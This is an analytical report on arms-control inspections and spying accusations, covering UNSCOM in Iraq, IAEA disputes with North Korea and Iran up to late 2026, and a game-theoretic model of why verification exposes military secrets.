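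The press reports did more damage to UNSCOM's chances of returning to Iraq. Richard Haass, a former White House adviser, told Frontline that Ritter's charges had helped discredit UNSCOM and so left Saddam Hussein freer to hide or develop weapons. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic 1999), Butler called it a travesty that Iraq and its friends had exploited the issue "with such dramatic success".

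But UNSCOM was already losing the Security Council's support. Kay thought that the coalition behind it had begun to weaken in 1994. France, Russia and China wanted to ease sanctions, and all three had commercial interests in Iraq. Secrecy made the division worse. Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, reported that only a few people, all from the United States, Britain, Australia or New Zealand, had full access to the listening system of March 1998. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation, told Weiner that letting in the French, Chinese and Russians "would kill it."

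The bombing began while the Council was still discussing the UNSCOM report that the United States and Britain used to justify it. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia and China declared the strikes illegal. Iraq said it would not discuss the return of monitors until the Council lifted sanctions. In *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, Ritter (2000) blamed Iraq's refusal to work with UNSCOM again on UNSCOM's link to the bombing.

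Ritter had earlier told Frontline that the blame lay with the Clinton administration and with Butler, who in his view had let Washington decide which inspections went ahead. He reasoned that UNSCOM had survived seven years of Iraqi obstruction, so something else must have ended it. But by 1998 an Iraqi refusal could divide the Council, which Ritter did not take into account. In 1991 a refusal had united it, and Cuba and Yemen, neither of them friendly to the United States, were the first to support Kay after the car park siege.

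### Why Iraq blocked the inspectors

Kay and Butler believed that Iraq obstructed inspections because it was hiding weapons. Kay said UNSCOM had to use the methods it did because Iraq would not comply. Butler told Scoblic that the crisis would have ended if Iraq had decided to give up the weapons. Butler once guessed that Iraq put ten people into the field for every inspector.

They were clearly right about the early years. Iraq hid its uranium-enrichment magnets in 1991. It denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, when UNSCOM presented evidence that Iraq had bought huge amounts of growth medium for bacteria. Ritter writes that after Kamel defected, Iraq admitted arming 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents.

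By 1998, though, Iraq had very little left to hide. Saddam Hussein had ordered his stocks secretly destroyed in 1991, and his officials had also destroyed records that could have proved it. A CIA review written after the invasion, which Pauly quotes, accepted that major concealment had ended in 1995. Shortly before the final break with UNSCOM, Saddam told his colleagues in a recorded meeting, "We have nothing; not even one screw." That was not quite true, since American forces later recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions dating from the 1980s. But he had no obvious reason to lie to the men who would be defending the policy.

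The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, took a harsher view of Saddam Hussein's intentions. It concluded that he had wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons programmes while appearing to cooperate with the UN. Pauly thinks he had abandoned that plan by 1993. They disagree about what he hoped to do later, but on either account he had no substantial arsenal to protect in 1998.

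Saddam Hussein had his own safety to protect, and the units that hid weapons also guarded him. Hamza told Frontline that inspectors looking for the weapons would have to get closer and closer to Hussein, because only the people around him knew what was going on. The inspectors would learn many of Iraq's other secrets on the way.

A raid in September 1997 shows how easily inspectors could mistake one kind of secret for the other. At a food laboratory in Baghdad, the inspector Diane Seaman seized briefcases of papers from the "biological activity" staff of the Special Security Organization. The papers mentioned the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, which Iraq had once turned into a weapon. Iraqi officials would not explain them, so Ritter set out at night for the organization's offices with 14 vehicles. Soldiers stopped the convoy, and an officer pointed a pistol at Ritter's head. Iraq then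 accused the American inspectors of spying and expelled them.

Frontline presented the papers as the first hard evidence that Saddam Hussein's security service was developing biological weapons. By 2000 Ritter had concluded that the staff only tested food and other things that came into contact with Saddam and senior officials. If he was right, the first major crisis of Butler's chairmanship began because inspectors mistook precautions against poisoning for weapons work.

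Inspectors were at the food laboratory partly because Kamel had defected. After that, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq hid things as well as what it hid, and asked to visit more military sites and palaces. According to the CIA review, the Iraqis took this as proof that disarmament was a pretext for overthrowing the government. They had reason to worry, given the failed coup of June 1996 and UNSCOM's recordings of Saddam Hussein's guards.

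Sanctions gave Iraq a different reason to stop cooperating. Saddam Hussein told his advisers several times that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Resolution 687 had promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping for immediate relief from sanctions, but got none. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

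Ekeus later said that UNSCOM's biggest problem had been persuading Iraq to cooperate, since lifting sanctions was politically too risky for American leaders. The CIA review found that Iraq imposed the August 1998 ban partly because it believed it would never be declared free of banned weapons. That October, Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made the removal of Saddam Hussein's government official American policy. The act may have contributed to Iraq's ban on monitoring at the end of October.

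Pauly makes the strongest case for this explanation, which he calls an assurance dilemma. A threat works only if its target believes that obeying will end the punishment. He argues that Iraq expected every new confession to bring more punishment, so it admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. The disclosures of 1995 seemed to confirm this, because they were largely genuine, yet Western analysts concluded from them that Iraq was a skilful liar.

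Pauly concedes that his theory cannot explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002. Washington was offering no better assurance by then, but it was much closer to invading. The episode suggests that a credible enough threat of force could still get inspectors into Iraq, at least for a while.

Some of the obstruction may have been unplanned. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders could not work out how much to reveal, because sanctions seemed likely to stay whether they confessed or denied. They also had trouble controlling subordinates. Officials feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam Hussein even if he had authorised it. An inspector kept waiting at a gate could not tell whether the government had ordered the delay or a local manager was acting out of fear.

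These explanations are largely compatible. Hiding weapons accounts for much of Iraq's behaviour up to 1995, while fear for Saddam's safety and despair over sanctions fit the later years better. The two later motives strengthened each other, because a government that expected sanctions to continue whatever it did had no reason to let foreigners study its leader's bodyguards. The remaining disagreement is over whether Iraq would have cooperated fully in return for a firm promise to lift sanctions. Butler thought Saddam Hussein would accept any relief and carry on making weapons. The United States never made the promise, so nobody can settle the question.

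Spying probably contributed to the end of the inspections, mainly by making them more dangerous for Saddam Hussein, but it is harder to argue that they would have continued without it. Even if UNSCOM had never intercepted a call, Iraq would still have faced inspections of its palaces, an American government that wanted Saddam gone, and sanctions with no end in sight.

### Did inspection files guide the bombs?

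Ritter accused the United States of using inspectors' knowledge to choose its bombing targets in December 1998. His evidence was a photograph from an American military briefing, which showed Special Republican Guard barracks in Tikrit. Ritter said nobody had known about the place until his team discovered it. The bombs had hit the two spots where the commander and Saddam Hussein's bodyguards slept, and he said only someone who had been inside could have known those locations.

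Butler told Frontline that he strongly doubted it. He said the Pentagon had a vast range of information, and he would be surprised if it relied on any one source for something as serious as targeting. Kamel was another possible source for such details, since he had commanded the Special Security Organization and had talked to American intelligence after he defected. Ritter's inference is reasonable, but the photograph does not prove it.

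William Arkin, an independent military analyst, found stronger evidence. For *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, published in the Washington Post in January 1999, he analysed the list of 100 targets and drew on exchanges with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Only 13 targets were facilities for chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Another 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police offices and the units that guarded and transported Saddam Hussein. Installations connected with his protection made up a fifth of the 1998 list, whereas the United States had bombed only two such installations in 1991.

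Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. UNSCOM had also used cameras to monitor all the suspected missile plants on the list. Its inspectors had catalogued individual machines there that Iraq could not replace, so planners knew what to destroy.

Officials explained the bombing of the Special Republican Guard by saying that it also protected weapons. DVIDS's *Strikes Damaged More than Expected, Shelton Says*, a US military news report, described its units as guarding suspected weapons programmes. Officials had admitted keeping unrelated intercepts, but in these accounts none acknowledged on the record that inspection files had guided the bombing. The claim remains reported but unproven, although Arkin's account makes it more likely than Butler allowed.

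Using the files this way would not have required covert collection. Inspectors had to record which door led to which office, and UNSCOM shared much of what it learned with American analysts by agreement. A sketch made for a second visit would be just as useful for planning an air strike. This spillover had far more serious consequences than an overheard conversation, and telling inspectors not to spy would not have prevented it.

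### The Amorim panel

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to chair a panel on Iraq's disarmament and on how to restore inspections. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were largely judging their own organisations' work. The panel reported in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999).

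It concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes." UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles Iraq had imported. It had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some empty, and over 600 tonnes of chemical agent. The IAEA saw no indication that Iraq had nuclear weapons, a meaningful amount of material for making them or any practical means of producing it.

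The gaps were mostly in what Iraq could prove it had destroyed:

- Iraq could not account for seven missiles it had built itself, for some missile propellant, or for the remains of 50 conventional warheads.
- About 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent were missing, along with evidence of what had happened to 500 aerial bombs designed for chemical weapons.
- UNSCOM still doubted what Iraq had said about producing the nerve agent VX and putting it into weapons.
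- It rejected Iraq's account of its biological programme as incomplete.

Panel members disagreed about how much these gaps mattered. They noted that nobody can be completely certain that a whole country has hidden nothing, and that governments must decide how much doubt to accept. They recommended combining the search for old weapons with long-term monitoring, in a system more intrusive than before.

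Springer connected the spying reports with two of the panel's recommendations, that the UN employ more inspectors directly and that monitoring be used only for purposes in the Council's resolutions. The panel also said that intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectorate, which would have ruled out the kind of exchange UNSCOM had made with Israel and the United States.

Amorim's panel warned most urgently about the absence of inspectors. The longer they were away, the harder it would be to re-establish what Iraq possessed, and the loss of confidence "could become irretrievable." The panel could design a better system, but it acknowledged that the system would be useless unless Iraq accepted it, which Iraq refused to do until late 2002.

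### Nearly four years without inspectors

Monitoring had made the missing items less worrying. While inspectors were visiting Iraq's factories, they could look for attempts to produce new weapons, even if they could not trace every old one. Ritter argued in 2000 that this had been enough. He wrote that a few hundred mustard shells had little military value because a serious attack would need thousands. Equipment for making chemical weapons could sit unnoticed in ordinary factories, but anyone using it would first have to connect it in a particular way, which inspectors would recognise.

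Ritter said that by this standard Iraq could be called disarmed as early as 1997. But in September 1998 he had told the US Senate that Iraq was not disarmed and remained an "ugly threat" to its neighbours. He could defend both statements, because the first was about Iraq's actual capability and the second was about the unfinished accounting that the Council demanded. But his argument depended on monitoring, which had ended.

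Without inspections, experts had to guess what Iraq was doing from its past behaviour. Butler told Frontline in April 1999 that there was "every reason to assume" Iraq was making new chemical and biological agents. Hamza estimated that Iraq could build a nuclear bomb within two to six months if it obtained the nuclear material abroad. Both men knew Iraq's programmes well, but there were no longer inspectors in its factories to check their claims.

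American leaders drew their own lesson from the earlier deceptions, and Vice President Dick Cheney claimed that defectors had often revealed more than inspections had. His claim overlooked the inspectors' role after Kamel defected, when Iraq handed over large quantities of documents and inspectors were there to receive and check them. A defector in 2001 or 2002 could make an allegation that nobody could investigate inside Iraq.

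When UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, began inspections in late 2002, its head, Hans Blix, found Iraqi officials making an "almost frantic" effort to produce evidence and witnesses. But they had little time, and few records to prove that the old weapons were gone. Continued monitoring after 1998 would have given governments a much firmer basis for judging Iraq's capabilities, though it might not have prevented the war. Pauly cites several signs that by mid-2002, months before the inspectors returned, President George W. Bush had decided to remove Saddam Hussein.

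Bush later wondered why Saddam Hussein, if he had no weapons, would risk a war he was almost certain to lose. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) offers the partial explanation that Saddam knew the state of his own programmes and felt that the Americans must know it too.

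## Accusations of spying against nuclear inspectors

IAEA inspectors were working in Iraq long before UNSCOM existed. By the agency's count, its safeguards staff worked in 182 states in 2017 and carried out more than 2,000 inspections. Nothing like the antennas in UNSCOM's camera system has been publicly revealed at the IAEA, but North Korea and Iran have accused it of serving foreign intelligence services. The dispute is mostly about what governments tell the agency about a host country and what they learn about that country from the agency.

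### An inspector's report to Washington

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that the Iraqis called Tamuz. Nine days later Roger Richter, an American who had been an IAEA inspector since 1978, resigned to testify in Washington. He told senators that about a year earlier he had sent the US mission to the IAEA a report on his concerns about the reactor, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981).

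Richter wanted to read part of the report aloud, but a State Department official told the senators it was secret. The chairman, Charles Percy, then read Richter the agency's statute, which forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their duties. Richter said the report contained his personal views and "some information I had provided."

Senator Alan Cranston had read the main passage to the committee the day before. In it, Richter warned that Iraq was working towards a nuclear weapons capability within five years and that safeguards could not detect plutonium production in a reactor of this type. JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents* reported that Cranston also had internal IAEA papers from American sources at the agency, so Richter may not have been the only one passing on information. A State Department spokesman confirmed that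 officials had received and read Richter's report, according to JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*.

Both the inspector and the government that received his report therefore acknowledged what had happened. It is less clear how much confidential information the report contained. In *Safeguards and Tamuz*, the agency's head of safeguards, Gruemm, dismissed an unnamed critic of the agency as a former inspector who "actually was never in Iraq." But if Richter never went there, anything he knew beyond the public record probably came from the agency's files or from colleagues, which makes a breach of confidentiality more likely.

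Gruemm also thought Richter was wrong about the reactor. To make plutonium in quantity, Iraq would have had to put 15 to 20 extra uranium elements into the core, surround it with more, and use several loads of French fuel a year. Inspectors would have noticed the changes, and France would have had to report the fuel. An American reply to Richter, which the IAEA checked and the committee printed with the hearing, conceded that the existing checks would not have been enough once the reactor was running, but said the agency was already planning stricter ones. Ten years later inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme, but it relied mainly on enriching uranium, so the discovery does not settle the argument about the reactor.

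There is no sign that Washington asked Richter to report or that his analysis reached Israel, and American officials told the committee they had no warning of the raid. By this report's definitions, his disclosure was a leak. Iraq had tried to protect itself by accepting only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors since 1976 and, more recently, one Frenchman. That kept Americans out of the reactor hall, but Richter, an American, worked in the same section in Vienna as the inspectors.

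### Intelligence from governments

Richter told the senators that inspectors had no authority to search for undeclared material. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, the agency began to look harder for such material, using tips from governments.

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains why intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret work, while inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look. For example, a government might give the inspection agency a photograph of a building. The agency's staff would compare it with the host's declarations and their own measurements, then ask the host to explain it or allow a visit. Acton notes that arms control agreements generally permit this kind of sharing but that it remains controversial.

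The International Atomic Energy Agency's use of American intelligence caused a crisis with North Korea in 1993. The year before, North Korea had declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that appeared to hold waste from the undeclared work. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. The agency showed the photographs to its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee its work.

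North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. It also objected that the photographs came from the United States, with which it had never signed a peace treaty, and that the agency would no longer be impartial if it acted on them. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It suspended that decision in June, then left in 2003.

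The agency had used American intelligence. The objection also had some merit in principle, because a state that can suggest sites for inspection could suggest a missile base it wants to see. But the agency also had evidence of its own, since it had found the discrepancy in samples that North Korea had allowed inspectors to take. North Korea produced no evidence that the request was a cover for spying.

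Governments that supply intelligence also worry that revealing what they know about another state's violations could expose how they found out. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international body can solve this problem if it can analyse and act on secret material without circulating it widely. They tested the idea with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

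The number of suspected facilities is an imperfect measure, since a state that hides its plant well also lowers it. But more intelligence should reveal more suspicious sites, so a fall in the number is some evidence that sharing deterred states from building them. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge the drawback that the arrangement gives well-informed states "a subtle form of influence."

Secrecy also puts the accused state at a disadvantage, though the summary of the findings does not list this. The agency may be unable to show the state the evidence against it without exposing the supplier's source. The state then has to answer a charge based on documents it cannot examine, perhaps from a government that has threatened to attack it. Iran has made this complaint for years.

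### Iran and the Israeli documents

Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018 and gave material from it to the IAEA. Yukiya Amano, then director general, was slow to follow it up, according to The Jerusalem Post. Rafael Grossi, who took over in late 2019, pressed Iran much harder. The agency questioned Iran about four places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Turquzabad and Marivan, where it suspected Iran had used or stored undeclared nuclear material.

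Iran also came to suspect the agency's equipment. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, where the agency had cameras. Iran suggested that the attackers might have used the cameras and refused to let inspectors install replacements. Grossi called the idea absurd. In December Iran and the agency agreed that Iranian security officials could examine a sample camera, and Iran let the agency install new ones.

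On 31 May 2025 the agency sent its member states a report on the four locations. The agency concluded that three had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* described the findings as clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but no evidence of a current illicit programme.

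Iran replied on 3 June in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It complained that the main conclusions came entirely from Israeli documents, and called Israel a "staunch enemy" that had sabotaged Iran's plants and assassinated its scientists. It said the photographs from Marivan were not authentic and that the agency had judged events at Varamin from one poor satellite image. It also said the agency was raising several allegations for the first time without having shown Iran any supporting documents.

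Iran was right that Israeli intelligence mattered a great deal. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, reported that much of the agency's report relied on evidence from the Mossad. Grossi replied that the agency had checked the documents independently.

Uranium particles are the strongest evidence for Grossi's position, because forged papers cannot explain uranium in the soil. Iran accepted that the particles were there. It said it had tried hard to find their source and now believed that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. It told the agency that its security services had found clues and that supporting documents might follow "in due course." A hostile service could have planted the uranium, but Iran's reply included no proof of this.

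### Iran's copies of the agency's files

The report of 31 May also accused Iran of spying on the agency, citing "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. These included questions inspectors planned to ask at upcoming inspections, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Knowing the questions, officials could agree on their answers in advance or clear out a room before inspectors asked to see it.

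Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reported that Grossi confirmed the finding on 9 June and said the incident dated back several years. Iran had already called the accusation slander and demanded that the agency withdraw it. The public accounts do not show whether Iran got the documents by hacking, through an informer or from a friendly government that had received them. The finding deserves more weight than an anonymous allegation because it is a formal one by an inspectorate that had seen the evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

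On 12 June the Iranian outlet Iran View 24 published documents about Grossi. Iran presented them as proof that he was working with Israel. The Jerusalem Post described them as public records of his visits to Israel, letters and emails between him and the Israeli ambassador to the agency, and some of the ambassador's personal emails. It thought Iran might have obtained them by hacking. Consulting an ambassador is part of Grossi's job, and the newspaper saw no evidence that he had abandoned his neutrality.

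An Israeli newspaper is not a neutral judge of this, but its description of the leaked material does not support the charge that Grossi was passing on secrets. Iran did have somebody's private correspondence with Grossi. It may have come from the ambassador's account, so it does not prove that Iran had broken into the agency's own files.

If the agency's finding is correct, Iran was spying on the same inspectorate it accused of spying. Iraq had reportedly used informers inside the IAEA for the same purpose. A host country has a motive to spy on inspectors because knowing what they suspect is almost as useful as keeping them out, and causes less trouble.

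### The June war and its accusations

On the day of the leak, the agency's Board censured Iran for failing to resolve the old questions about uranium. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined. Twelve days of strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. The agency did not condemn the attacks. An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, called this the final straw for Iran.

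Less than a day into the ceasefire, Iran's parliament approved a bill to suspend cooperation with the agency. Members accused the agency of supplying intelligence that had helped the United States and Israel attack nuclear plants and kill key people. Under the law, any future inspection needs approval from the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body. The inspectors left in early July, and more accusations followed within days.

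On 5 July Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of parliament, claimed that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reported no evidence for this and no reply from the agency to that particular charge. A leak is possible, because inspectors interview engineers and the agency must keep notes. But Israel had other sources. The UN Security Council had put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best known of the scientists, on a public sanctions list in 2007, 13 years before his assassination, and the archive the Mossad seized in 2018 probably contained many more names.

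A week later Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of parliament's security committee, said that guards found microchips in inspectors' shoes every time they searched them. Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025) quoted him as saying it was "a fact, not a slogan" that the inspectors were spies. He offered no chip, photograph or inspector's name, and the article carried no response from the agency. This claim is unsupported too, and the lack of any chip counts against it, because Iran should have had plenty to show if guards had found them every time.

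Nabavian also asked how the outside world had learned about the enrichment plant at Natanz if inspectors had not revealed it. An exiled Iranian opposition group had announced the site in August 2002, about six months before inspectors first went there. His complaint that Western states received Iran's nuclear statistics from Grossi was accurate, since reporting to member states is the agency's purpose.

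The newspaper Kayhan, which answers to the Supreme Leader's office, repeated the story about the shoes and urged Iran to "blind the eyes of Mossad and the CIA", according to Iran International's *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025). Kayhan had earlier called for Grossi's arrest and execution. The foreign ministry was more conciliatory, and its spokesman said Iran was still a party to its safeguards agreement and was discussing a new framework with the agency.

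In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement for cooperation. Eghtesad Online's *Iran Warns IAEA Deal Will Be Voided If Hostile Actions Recur* (2025) reported that the Supreme National Security Council approved it but warned that any new hostile act would end it. Inspectors did not get back into the bombed plants.

A new war that began on 28 February 2026 has also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), though there has been no major attack on them since June 2025. In September 2026 Iran claimed that confidentiality breaches at the agency had helped saboteurs attack Iranian plants, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). The brief item from the state news agency named no specific document or breach.

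Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. The next month he proposed that inspectors return in small steps, but Iran declined to discuss it, saying the security situation made inspections impossible, according to News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Grossi reported that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

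Iran's reply that week was its most serious argument so far, and it accused no inspector of spying. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quoted Iran as saying that the United States, as a Board member, would "inevitably" learn what inspectors found, and that there was no guarantee it would not use the information for further attacks. Iran also pointed out that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

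The first part of this is true. The United States sits on the Board, and Israel is a member of the agency with its own ambassador. The agency's reports also reach people outside member governments. The IAEA's November report on Iran, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), was marked "For official use only", yet anyone can read it on a public website about Iran's weapons programmes. Journalists quoted the report of 13 November 2026 on the day it came out.

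After an air strike, an ordinary safeguards report could harm the host by helping the attacker choose new targets, because inspectors would have to report which equipment had survived and where the enriched uranium was. Military planners reportedly used UNSCOM's files to choose targets in Iraq in 1998. There is no public evidence that anyone has used IAEA findings this way in Iran, but it is plausible that someone would.

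### Suspicion of the agency's software

Iran's supporters have also been suspicious of MOSAIC, a set of more than 20 software applications that the IAEA built in a three-year project to modernise its safeguards work. Staff use it to plan inspections, record their work and write reports, so it sounds like a fairly ordinary office system.

Palantir, an American data-analysis company that started out working for the Pentagon and the CIA, also has software called Mosaic. MintPress News, a partisan American website, says Bloomberg reported that the IAEA uses this software to sort data. Some later writers treat Palantir's Mosaic and the IAEA's MOSAIC as a single system for spying on Iran. Klarenberg (2025), in *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon*, says that Palantir created MOSAIC and that the software has been central to inspections for a decade.

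Alastair Crooke, a former British diplomat, gives a more dramatic version. In a passage quoted in the Brownstone Institute's *Did AI Almost Start World War III*, he writes that the software infers "hostile intent" from people's behaviour and communications instead of relying on confirmed evidence. He adds that Iran claimed the documents leaked on 12 June showed Grossi sharing the software's output with Israel. The Jerusalem Post's description of the leak mentions letters, emails and records of visits, but no sharing of the software's output. The claim is therefore unsupported, and it reaches English readers second-hand.

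According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi*, a machine-written summary of a meeting, Grossi rejected the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform." He said that AI helps staff filter and sort scientific papers, industrial data and other open sources, but that inspectors draw the conclusions. According to the summary, he denied that Palantir's software replaced inspections. That does not rule out that the agency used it in some form, which is plausible. Nothing public shows that the software produced the agency's conclusions on Iran, which drew on Israeli documents and uranium particles, both older and more familiar sources.

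The suspicion is still hard to dispel. Iran can refuse an inspector because of his nationality and can search his shoes, but it has no comparable way to check a program running in Vienna. It must trust the agency's account of what data the program uses, what it produces and who else sees the results. That account is harder to trust when the supplier has a history of CIA contracts, even if the software only sorts newspaper articles.

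### Fear or pretext?

Outsiders have no recordings of Iran's leaders in private, as they have of Saddam Hussein, and must judge them by what they do.

One way to judge an accusation of spying is to ask whether the host's demand would solve the problem it complains about. At Karaj in 2021, Iran said it distrusted the agency's cameras, examined a sample and then accepted new ones. A government that really wanted to know whether a camera was safe might do the same, although the delay also kept the agency from watching the workshop for months.

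Iran's motives for the 2025 law suspending cooperation are more mixed. Iran wants guarantees that nobody will attack its nuclear sites, which is consistent with a fear that attackers will use inspectors' findings to target them. But according to the Stimson Center's analyst, it has also made cooperation conditional on respect for what it considers its right to enrich uranium and on an end to hostile resolutions by the Board. Meeting those two conditions would not reduce the danger from a spy among the inspectors. The analyst calls the suspension both a defence against aggression and a calculated attempt to get better terms.

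Iran's explanation for rejecting certain European inspectors combines retaliation with distrust. In a June 2025 note circulated by the IAEA, Iran said it had withdrawn their approval in response to a "political action" by Britain, France and Germany on the agency's Board. It also said that nobody could expect it to have full confidence in inspectors from such states. Iran added that the loss of a few inspectors hardly mattered because 125 remained assigned to it. The IAEA disagreed, because it had lost some of its most experienced inspectors.

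Timing is a weaker guide. The allegations about shoes and scientists' names came after parliament had voted to suspend cooperation, which makes them look like justifications for a decision already made. But they also came after a war in which Israel had killed Iranian scientists, and that might well lead a frightened government to look for informers. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in November 2026 that blaming Iran for the lack of inspections reversed cause and effect. He has a point about 2025, since inspectors were still working in Iran when the bombing began. But his argument does not explain Iran's false or incomplete answers about the four locations, which go back years before the war.

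Iran lets inspectors into Bushehr, where an attacker would learn little, but keeps them away from the bombed sites. A government that feared another strike would do this, but so would one hiding material for a weapon, so the pattern of access doesn't establish Iran's motive.

In Iran's case the two motives may be impossible to separate because both concern the same uranium. The Stimson analyst put the stock enriched to 60% at nearly 900 pounds, enough for several weapons after further enrichment. If Iran tells the agency where the uranium is, the United States will find out and may bomb it. Keeping the location secret makes the uranium safer from attack and also more useful in negotiations or for a bomb, so an official could sincerely fear an attack and also welcome the other advantages of secrecy.

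A credible promise not to attack would help show which motive matters more, because it would address Iran's fear of spying without giving Iran anything else it wants. If Iran still refused to say where the uranium was, that fear would look much more like a pretext. Such a promise would have been hard to make and even harder to believe in November 2026, when the United States had been at war with Iran for nine months and people were speculating about new strikes.

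## Why checking compliance exposes secrets

Iran's argument in November 2026 would hold even if every inspector were honest, because an accurate report could show an enemy what to bomb. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Rivals could both save money by agreeing to stop an arms race, but they seldom do. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, since a country could remove doubts about its compliance by letting inspectors look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to show why a country might refuse such inspections even if it would have kept the agreement.

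### The two requirements

The model is a game between two states. State A does the monitoring, and state B is the host, which might arm. They are bargaining over something both want, such as territory. Each round goes as follows:

1. A either attacks or offers B a share of what they are disputing. An "attack" can be any costly response to B's arming, including air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own, and it ends the game.
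2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed.
3. B accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
4. If B has accepted, it decides in secret whether to spend an amount k on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ.
5. The next round begins, and A may learn that B tried. The chance of this is τ<sub>c</sub> if B is closed and A has only its own satellites, spies and intercepts. It is τ<sub>o</sub>, which is at least as high, if B is open.

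If B succeeds in arming, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. W denotes what each state could expect from a conflict, with a superscript for the state and a subscript for B's condition: n for newly armed, o for open and c for closed. A does at least as well in a conflict against an open B as against a closed one, because monitoring may have revealed B's weaknesses.

Without an agreement, B tries to arm and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B stays closed because openness would help A in a war, not to hide its intentions, which A has already worked out. A state that keeps inspectors out may therefore be protecting its defences in general rather than hiding a banned weapon.

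In an agreement, B promises not to arm and A promises better offers. If inspectors are to monitor it, two conditions must hold. The transparency requirement is that B must be likely enough to get caught:

δ[λ + τ<sub>o</sub>(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> − V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup>]

Here δ is the value of the next round relative to this one, V<sub>p</sub> is what a state gets once A has caught and punished B, and S is what the agreement saves the two states compared with that outcome. The left-hand side is the most B can lose, multiplied by the chance that A learns of an attempt to arm, either because it succeeds or because it fails and A detects it. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from one attempt, minus the cost.

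The security requirement is that monitoring must not make an attack too attractive to A:

1 + δW<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> − k + δ[λW<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> + (1 − λ)V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup>] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is everything the two states can divide between them, now and in future. The left-hand side adds up what each could get by breaking the agreement. A could use what it has learned and attack, which is worth W<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup>. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, and V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup> is what it would get if that attempt failed. If the left-hand side is larger, no division will keep both states in the agreement.

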